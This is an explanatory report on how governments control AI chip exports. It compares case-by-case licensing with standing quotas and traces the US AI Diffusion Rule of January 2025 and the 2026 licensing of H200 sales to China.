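# Case-by-case licensing and standing quotas for AI chips

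## What is the difference between licensing a purchase and allocating a quota?

Companies train and run advanced AI models on specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. These chips supply computing power, or "compute", which governments have started to treat as a strategic good. The United States first restricted exports of powerful AI chips in October 2022 and has rewritten its rules repeatedly since.

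A government can control purchases of AI chips in two basic ways. Under case-by-case licensing, officials approve or refuse each proposed purchase. Under a standing quota, they fix in advance how much each country or company may acquire in a set period.

### Why governments can control chips, and why chips are scarce

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is easier to govern than trained models, published algorithms and most data, which anyone who gets hold of them can copy. Hardware is physical, and large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Officials can count chips and compare their specifications. A regulator also has only a handful of companies to watch at the top of the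 supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre processor design when the paper appeared.

The control is far from complete, though. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its customers are running there, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Most users of AI chips also rent them over a network, so a rule about buying chips may miss the people who use them.

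Electricity was the usual limit on new AI data centres in 2024 and 2025, but by spring 2026 the limit was the supply of chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. TSMC's production lines for the newest AI processors had been running near or above full capacity since late 2025, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Memory is just as scarce. Three companies dominate the market, and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need uses three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The manufacturers had been hurt by earlier gluts and invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI demand took off. As a result, the Nvidia H100, a chip announced in 2022, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years before, although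 ageing chips normally get cheaper. TSMC's chief executive does not expect supply to meet demand until 2027.

A licence for one buyer takes much more from other buyers when factories have no spare capacity. After regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of its H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity in March 2026 to a newer chip with confirmed American orders. CNAS concludes that allocation has become zero-sum and uses this to argue against selling to China. One can reject that policy and still accept the supply figures, many of which come from the chipmakers' own earnings calls. A shortage also makes a quota less valuable, because a right to buy 100,000 chips is useless if no manufacturer will supply them.

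### The two methods

Four features separate them.

| | Case-by-case licensing | Standing quota |
|---|---|---|
| When officials decide | When an application arrives | Before the period begins |
| What they count | Possibly nothing; they can also weigh the buyer, the intended use and the security of the site | A quantity: chips, processing performance, arithmetic operations or cluster size |
| Who holds the right | The applicant, for the transaction described | A country, company or other holder, for any purchases within the quantity |
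| What happens at the limit | There is no built-in limit, so the next application gets its own decision | Purchases stop until the next period, or need special permission |

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, decides on license applications after consulting other departments. An application may face a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or a review with no default answer. This report calls all three "case-by-case" licensing because an official still has to decide on each application, but BIS regulations use the term only for the third. In January, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that moved exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in the regulations' sense, provided that the exporter met certain conditions.

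A cap is an upper limit on a total, whether or not anyone has divided it up, while a quota is an amount assigned to a particular holder. If the holder is a country, its quota acts as a cap on the total for all the companies that want chips there, and someone still has to decide how many each company gets.

### What a quota counts

Counting chips is simple but crude, because one chip can do many times the work of another. American rules instead use total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

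TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by bit length roughly offsets the difference. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

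NVIDIA advertises that the H100 performs 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure relies on sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate by exploiting regular patterns of zeros in a model's numbers (NVIDIA, 2022). The official definition of TPP excludes sparsity, which halves the figure to 1,979 trillion. This already includes the factor of 2, so multiplying by 8 bits gives 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same. One of the thresholds at which export controls begin is 4,800 TPP, and the H100 has more than three times that.

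A total of TPP can also be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply it. This is the total divided by about 15,800, the TPP of one H100.

The measure has known faults. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington research group, notes that the H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory, and that by Nvidia's account it can run language models up to twice as fast. A buyer with a fixed allowance of TPP would therefore choose H200s. (The January 2026 rule on sales to China limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.) TPP can also overstate the useful performance of newer chips. Nvidia's GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8. The 4-bit figure gives it a TPP of 60,000, or 3.8 H100-equivalents, but at 8 bits it does only about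 2.5 times the work of an H100. In late 2025 leading developers were still mostly not using the 4-bit mode for training, so a quota in TPP would have been partly used up by speed they could not yet exploit.

Policies also use two other units, training compute and cluster size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, whereas TPP is a rate. A thousand H100s running for a month perform as many operations as a hundred running for ten months at the same pace, and proposals to limit training usually count this total. Cluster size is the computing capacity available to a user at once. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a BIS rule of November 2026 that uses this measure. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that they know gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access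 to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The rule applies regardless of who bought the chips, and it counts capacity spread over several linked data centres.

### Five buyers and 100,000 chips

The methods can lead to very different results. Suppose a regulator is willing to let 100,000 chips a year reach a country. Five companies there, A to E, apply in alphabetical order, and each wants 40,000.

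| Buyer | Each application judged alone | Quota filled first come, first served | Quota divided equally in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| B | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| C | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| D | 40,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| E | 40,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If officials judge each application alone, they approve all five, because the companies are respectable and 40,000 is well under the limit. The country then receives twice what the regulator meant to accept, although no single decision was obviously bad. Officials could avoid this by keeping a running total, but then C would receive half of what it asked for and D and E would receive nothing, for reasons unrelated to those companies. The regulator would in effect be running an unpublished quota. Nervous officials might instead refuse A and B because they fear later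 applications. Licensing alone could leave the total anywhere between zero and 200,000.

A quota filled in order of arrival keeps the total within the limit, but it gives buyers a reason to apply early and ask for more than they need. If A had asked for 100,000, it could have taken the whole quota. Chip customers have over-ordered even without a quota. CNAS reports that during the shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, they double-booked orders to secure supply, and manufacturers mistook those orders for real demand and overbuilt.

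Dividing the quota in advance removes the race, and each company knows on the first day of the year how many chips it can have. But the shares may not match what the companies need. A's project might need 40,000 chips in one place and be pointless with 20,000. E might find that it wants only 5,000, leaving 15,000 unused unless the rules let E sell them or hand them back. Equal shares are also only one way to divide the quota, and any other would need to be justified.

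If B is a front for a buyer the regulator wants to exclude, a licensing officer who examines B might notice. Under either form of quota, B would still receive its chips. The total would be correct, but a large share of it would go to that buyer. This is the main reason to combine licensing with quotas.

### Bans, taxes and licences to train

A ban sets the quantity at zero and leaves officials nothing to decide. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, but an applicant can still try to overcome it.

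A tax raises the price and lets buyers choose how much to buy. A charge on each chip might cut the five companies' purchases from 200,000 chips to 100,000, or only to 150,000, and the regulator wouldn't know which until afterward.

A licence to train or deploy a model concerns what somebody does with compute once they have it. A company that lawfully owns 40,000 chips could still need permission to train a very large model on them, and a company that rents all its chips might need the same permission. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate deployment too, but doubt this would be enough for the gravest risks. Copies of a finished model are hard to trace because running one takes relatively little compute. A regulator has a better chance of detecting training, which takes a great deal.

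### The common hybrids

The AI Diffusion Rule, an American quota system from January 2025 that officials never enforced, combined quotas with licences in several ways. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher then at RAND, described them in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

Exporters to most countries would still have applied for licences, and each licence would have counted against that country's cap of roughly 50,000 H100s, in order of arrival. This is the first-come queue from the example with screening added. The January 2026 rule on sales to China contains a looser version. The exporter must certify that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If those customers have received 300,000 units, the ceiling is 150,000, and it rises as American sales rise. Officials still decide on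 each application, so they can refuse a licence even when shipments are under the ceiling.

A small-order exemption means officials don't have to review minor cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year to any one final recipient without a licence. The exemption is in effect a small quota, the same size for every recipient. It did not limit the total, so thirty recipients at the maximum would have had about 51,000 H100s between them.

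The remaining hybrid is to vet a buyer once. A buyer that satisfies officials about its security and customers becomes a validated end user, and can then receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS opened this route to data centres in 2024, according to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the Diffusion Rule. The rule split the status in two. A company based in the United States or one of 18 close allies could seek a single authorisation to build across most of the world, while a company based elsewhere needed a new one for each country. Both kinds of authorisation had their own caps. Officials still use judgement, but they apply it to the buyer, making one large decision instead of many small ones, so a mistake does more harm.

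BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. That ended the small-order exemption and the validated status for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, although the replacement exempts deals in the United Arab Emirates that involve only preapproved entities, which is a similar form of vetting. Otherwise the new rule relies on licences. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that advanced chips already needed a licence in about 40 countries, and that the rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

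## How did the US quota system of January 2025 work, and why was it never enforced?

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to start complying. Exporters already needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, including China. The rule extended this requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it for most buyers through exceptions, quotas and approvals of individual companies.

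The controls covered chips of 4,800 TPP or more, plus some less powerful chips with high performance for their area. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres could still go to most countries without a licence. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and copying them is enough to copy the model.

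### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the United States and 18 allies in the most favoured group. The allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. A company with its headquarters and its data centre in these countries could buy chips without a licence. It had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent those companies enough capacity to train one of the most advanced models. Sellers had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

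At the other extreme, BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The presumption also covered any company headquartered in one of these places, wherever it wanted to install the chips.

The quotas applied to a middle group of all other countries, including India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the remaining 17 members of the European Union. The location of a company's headquarters mattered here too, so a Polish company that opened a data centre in Germany would still be in the middle group.

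### The country quota

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Since one H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the conversion is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A country that bought newer chips would have reached the limit with far fewer of them. Nvidia's GB300 has a TPP of 60,000, so the allocation would have covered about 13,200 of them. Every country started with the same allocation, so India's was no larger than Luxembourg's.

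BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country's allocation was full, then apply the rule's "policy of denial". The allocation was a cumulative total for three years and did not renew annually. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards it, and chips that later broke, went missing or were resold out of the country would stop counting. However, BIS planned to track how much of the allocation had been used by adding up the TPP it had licensed, which could differ from what a country had actually installed.

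Some provisions discouraged buyers from claiming more than they needed. Each application had to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS would generally license only the quantity on it. The licence would expire after one year, whereas most export licences last four. In the example of five buyers sharing 100,000 chips, company A would have needed a contract to buy all 100,000 to take the whole quota. But the rule let buyers make their orders conditional on receiving a licence, so a buyer with enough money could still have ordered early and ordered more than it needed.

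A government could get its country's allocation raised to as much as double, or 1.58 billion TPP (just under 100,000 H100s), if it assured the United States that it would protect the chips. The regulations' list of countries that had given such assurances was empty that January in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). It was still empty in July, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces customs regulations (*Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, 2025).

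### Ways to buy outside the quota

The allocation limited only what buyers could obtain through ordinary licences. A separate exception for small orders let each buyer in the middle group obtain up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per year if it bought directly from an exporter and not through a distributor. The limit applied to the parent company that ultimately owned the chips, so a buyer could not multiply it by creating subsidiaries. Sellers could not know what a buyer had obtained elsewhere, so they relied on the buyer's signed statement that it was still under the limit, and had to send BIS a copy within 30 days after shipping.

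A buyer that used the exception fully in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have received about 5,100 H100s, none of which would have counted against its country's allocation.

Larger buyers could become validated end users. A national validated end user had its own allocation in each country where BIS had authorised it to build, and the allocation grew as follows:

| Period | Cumulative limit per company, per country (TPP) | Approximate H100s |
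|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
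| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

BIS based these figures on its estimates of how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, and set each limit about 12 months behind those estimates. By 2027, a single validated company could have had more than six times as many chips in a country as the country's own allocation allowed. Several such companies could have operated in the same country, each with a full allocation. So the 790 million TPP allocation would not really have capped a country's total, which would have depended mostly on how many companies BIS agreed to validate.

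To be validated, a company needed data centres that met the security standard the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and each site needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese suppliers. Twice a year, it had to give BIS an inventory of its chips and a list of its customers. Applicants had to explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. The guidelines also called for an arrangement between the company's government and the United States.

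Companies from the favoured group could apply for universal status, a single authorisation that covered most of the world. Companies with this status could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7% in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These percentages were based on all the computing power a company owned, including that of its parent companies and subsidiaries.

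An American company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore have installed up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could have gone to middle-group countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, which is more than a country's whole default allocation. A company with 100,000 chips could have put only 7,000 in any one such country. Percentage limits favour large companies, although a smaller one could have applied for national status in the country where it wanted to build.

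### One purchase, several outcomes

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2026 and a Polish cloud company without validated status had wanted 5,000 H100s, or about 79 million TPP. That is nearly three times the yearly limit for small orders, so the seller would have had to apply for a licence and attach the purchase order. BIS would have presumed approval, while still checking the buyer, if Poland had enough of its allocation left, and would have refused if the allocation was used up.

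The purchase would have counted against Poland's allocation when BIS approved the application, even if the chips arrived months later. It would have used a tenth of the total.

The result changes if the company becomes a national validated end user first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary company, ABC. Before validation, any TPP that BIS licenses to ABC counts against the host country's total. After validation, ABC no longer needs licences and draws on its own allocation. The example leaves open whether chips that ABC bought earlier would then be subtracted from the country's total.

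The Polish company could also have split the purchase into small orders over three years, or rented the capacity from an American provider with universal status. A rental would have counted toward the provider's 7% limit for Poland, not toward Poland's allocation.

| Route | Limit | Counts against the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | About 1,700 H100s per buyer per year | No |
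| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027 | Yes, once BIS approves it |
| National validated end user | 40,000 H100s per company per country, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's computing power in one country, 25% across the middle group | No |

### Why the drafters wanted quotas

Earlier US controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips away from hostile armed forces and intelligence services. The Diffusion Rule addressed very large clusters in countries the United States did not regard as hostile. BIS feared that chips or finished models in these countries could end up in China, and cited reports that Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in places without controls. It also thought that American developers would need to build some large clusters abroad, and that foreign companies would find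 valuable uses for AI that American ones would miss. A ban would have prevented both. Quotas would have allowed ordinary commercial use to grow while keeping the clusters that could train the most advanced models in places BIS trusted.

The limits were also meant to keep the largest clusters and newest models from spreading abroad until a generation later, giving officials time to learn what each generation could do and to prepare safeguards. The White House had a commercial aim as well. Its fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

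BIS said it published figures three years ahead to make the system predictable. A validated company would have benefited most, because nobody else could use up its allocation. An unvalidated buyer would have known its country's total but not how much of it other buyers would leave. BIS planned to set the figures for years after 2027 through annual reviews.

BIS may not have minded that ordinary buyers were less certain. It expected the country allocations to encourage companies to seek validated status and accept the security conditions that came with it. A tight allocation would have given companies more reason to do this than a loose one.

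### The objections

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as the government announced it, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Nvidia and its competitor AMD argued that limits on American chips could push some countries to buy from China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule sent a message to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for the AI they wanted.

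This seems overstated for many buyers. A university or mid-sized company that needed a few hundred chips a year would never have reached a limit. A company that needed tens of thousands could have applied for validated status, but would then have had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips. That requirement gave companies that badly wanted American hardware a reason to avoid Chinese suppliers.

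The objection is stronger for companies that could not meet the security conditions and for governments planning beyond 2027. A government that doubts it can keep buying American chips has reason to cultivate a second supplier even if it never fills its allocation. It is hard to guess how many would have done so, and the number depends partly on whether China had enough good chips to sell them. Nvidia and AMD also had a commercial interest in their prediction, because they stood to lose sales. Some AI companies, however, publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

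The European Commission objected to the ranking of countries. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the rule would damage American relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". He wanted every EU country to be able to buy advanced chips without limits. Doubling Poland's allocation would not have met this objection, because German companies would still have needed no allocation. BIS could have met it by putting all 27 EU members in the favoured group, but it would then have had to trust each of them to prevent diversion.

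The quotas also posed a practical problem for sellers, who might spend months negotiating a contract only to find that other companies' purchases had filled the country's cap.

BIS partly addressed this uncertainty by setting up a public dashboard to show each country's allocation and how much of it BIS had licensed so far. With regular updates, a seller could have seen that a country was close to its limit. But the dashboard left out applications still under review. If a country had 50 million TPP left and two sellers, both relying on that figure, each applied to ship 40 million, BIS could not have approved both in full. Sellers could have limited the damage by making their contracts conditional on a licence. Publishing the total of pending applications would have removed most of the remaining uncertainty, but it would also have revealed something about competitors' plans.

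Critics also complained about the burden on companies. When the government released the rule, MeriTalk reported that industry executives had warned it would derail AI progress and stifle innovation in America. BIS expected only about 800 additional submissions from exporters and estimated that a licence application would take about half an hour to complete. These figures leave out what would have been the main expense, bringing data centres up to the security standard and keeping them there. But the heaviest requirements fell on companies that chose to seek validation, and companies in the favoured group could mostly keep buying as before.

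### How the rule ended

The Trump administration sided with the critics. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. The comment period was still open, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 public comments by the time it closed. President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, where several countries would have been subject to the quotas.

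The announcement did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months while officials did not enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether this was proper. In its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026), GAO concluded that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The planned rescission was not yet a final action because the department had not taken the steps needed to complete it.

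Exporters also had to work out which requirements still applied. The same paragraph of the regulations contained both the new worldwide licence requirement and an older one, which covered sales to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the older requirement remained in force, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Meanwhile, the Commerce Department drafted a replacement rule that would have imposed stricter conditions on larger clusters, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

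The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of a rule mainly about renting chips over a network. The rule abolished the three groups of countries, according to another law firm's summary, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also ended the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights, as Holland & Knight report. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's statement that the old framework "has never been enforced".

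The quotas were therefore never tested. BIS never had to refuse a sale because a country had reached its limit, and nobody found out whether the quotas would have reduced diversion or sent buyers to China. BIS last updated the dashboard on 15 January 2025, the day it published the rule.

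## What happened when chip sales to China were licensed one application at a time?

The United States kept its licence requirement for chip sales to China but changed how officials judged applications. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect with a rule on 15 January 2026. By 11 May, officials had approved sales of almost 880,000 chips by Nvidia and AMD, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any.

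### What exporters had to certify

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits eligible chips to a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, qualifies, as does AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Nvidia's newer GB300 is far over the limit. According to BIS's summary, the rule also covers only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, which would stop an exporter from designing a new chip for China just under the limits.

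Case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial only if the chips leave from the United States and the user is in China or Macau. Shipments straight from Taiwan to China still face that presumption, as do sales to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. Factories in Taiwan assemble the H200, so Nvidia has to send it through the United States on its way to China. That route lets the US government check the chips and collect a 25% tariff, according to Dhar in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*.

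To get the more lenient review, an exporter must certify a long list of facts, or commit to doing so before shipping. Otherwise the presumption of denial still applies.

Several of the certifications protect American buyers. The exporter tells BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to customers in the United States, and certifies that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, including new orders. It also certifies that it will not divert factory capacity that could have made similar or better chips for American users. Read strictly, this promise is hard to keep while TSMC's most advanced lines are full, unless the exporter is selling chips already in stock.

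An independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm that each shipment matches the specifications in the application, and it can do this by testing a sample from each batch. Testing would catch a chip that is faster than the exporter declared, but it can't show where the chip goes next.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that nobody involved in the sale is on the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist, or on certain sanctions lists. It must describe the physical security of the buyer's site and how the buyer screens its own customers.

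Many of the buyers are cloud companies that rent out their chips, so the rule covers remote users too. The exporter must list any intended renters based in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are based there. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

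Most of this information comes from the buyer. An American chip company has to ask a Chinese cloud provider who its customers are, then send the answer to BIS. BIS committed to routinely checking the relevant parts, using whatever methods it thought appropriate. It expected only about 100 extra applications a year, so it could in principle examine each one closely.

### A cap inside the licensing system

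The rule also limits the total to 50% of American sales of the same chip. BIS's introduction to the rule expresses this in shipments, but the binding text counts processing performance:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States

The American figure covers the period from the day the chip first shipped to commercial customers in the United States to the day of the application. Every unit of a given chip has the same TPP, so counting units or TPP gives the same answer.

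This cap covers all Chinese buyers together, and officials decide who gets the chips within it. Each product has its own cap, so selling H200s doesn't reduce the number of MI325Xs that can be sold. A product's cap can grow only while Americans keep buying that chip, and it levels off as they move to newer models. Outsiders cannot calculate the cap because exporters report their American shipments to BIS in the application, not to the public.

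BIS wanted the conditions to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and to keep the sales from straining American supply. Tying China's cap to American purchases makes sense for those purposes, especially as American companies can also buy newer chips that China cannot. It makes less sense if the worry is what China's armed forces could do with a particular amount of compute, because the cap would have been ten times as high if Americans had bought ten times as many H200s.

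### What officials approved

The totals became public on 19 November 2026, when Representative Brian Mast used his authority as a committee chair to release confidential licensing records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). A BIS summary dated 11 May shows that companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips since December and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The approved applications averaged roughly 42,000 chips each.

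The committee drew attention to four buyers. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* sets out. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. The records also cover ByteDance, which created TikTok, and the ride-hailing company DiDi. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* breaks down some of the larger approvals by supplier:

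| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia H200s | AMD MI325Xs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | About 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | About 75,000 | About 75,000 | About 150,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |

The repeated figure of 75,000 probably comes from a limit that officials were discussing in March. Each Chinese customer would have been allowed 75,000 H200s, with AMD's chips counting towards the limit, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*. But Tencent and ByteDance each received about twice that number, so if officials did adopt a limit, they seem to have applied it to each supplier separately.

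The January rule contains no such limit, so a company reading it would not have known the limit existed. Officials can reasonably use a rule of thumb when they have many similar applications to decide, but a standard maximum for each customer is effectively a quota.

### What reached China

An approval allows a sale but does not require one. The committee's records list the approved licences as "not shipped". On 24 February, an official in charge of export enforcement told the committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, the Commerce Department had cleared around 10 Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Nvidia still hadn't delivered any, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told lawmakers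 that "very few shipments" had been made under the licences, the South China Morning Post reported.

The main obstacle was the Chinese government, whose permission Chinese companies also need to import the chips. It was weighing AI developers' demand for American hardware against its long effort to build up domestic suppliers such as Huawei. It had already rejected an American offer of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. For the first few months of 2026 it would not let Chinese companies buy the H200 either, which delayed the first shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

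Beijing relented in August, and ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries. But it too decided case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland. They were to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. (James gives each company's American allowance as up to 100,000 chips, which does not match the committee's records.)

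Sales then picked up. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to the end of October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. The share had been below 1% in the previous quarter. At an assumed price of around $30,000 per chip, used only to give a sense of scale, $2.4 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May.

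In November, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, even those with American licences. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, announced the halt to investors. The company gave no reason.

A completed sale therefore needed an American licence, room under the 50% cap, a Chinese import licence and a seller that still wanted to sell. For most of the period, the obstacle was China's government. The low number of deliveries is weak evidence of how strict the American reviewers were, because they could not have counted on Beijing to keep refusing imports. The approvals are better evidence of what the reviewers were willing to accept.

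### Can acceptable purchases add up to an unacceptable total?

One objection to case-by-case licensing is that individually acceptable purchases can add up to a total nobody chose. In the example of five buyers, officials who judged each application alone approved 200,000 chips when they had meant to accept 100,000. This objection depends on whether the total matters. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, argued that it does in a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary objecting to the H200 decision. He wrote that total computing power, not the efficiency of each chip, would continue to drive AI progress, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

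The approvals certainly add up to a lot. If every approved chip were an H200, the total would be:

879,868 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given each country in its middle group 790 million TPP for three years. BIS approved at least 17 times that amount for China in about five months. The actual multiple is somewhat higher because AMD's chip has a higher TPP than the H200, but the limit of 21,000 TPP per chip keeps it below 23.4.

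This comparison shows scale and little else. The 2025 quota didn't account for a country's size, excluded what validated companies could buy, and never applied to China. The old rule was meant to keep China's purchases at roughly zero, so a critic who thinks 880,000 chips is too many can cite it only in support of a limit near zero.

The records also support the argument less than the total suggests, because many of the individual purchases were very large. An approval for 75,000 H200s is about 1.2 billion TPP, one and a half times a middle-group country's entire quota. Six approvals in the table above are about that size, and together they make up half of the total. No official could have mistaken them for small orders that added up. With only 21 approved applications, officials could also have totalled the chips in a few minutes.

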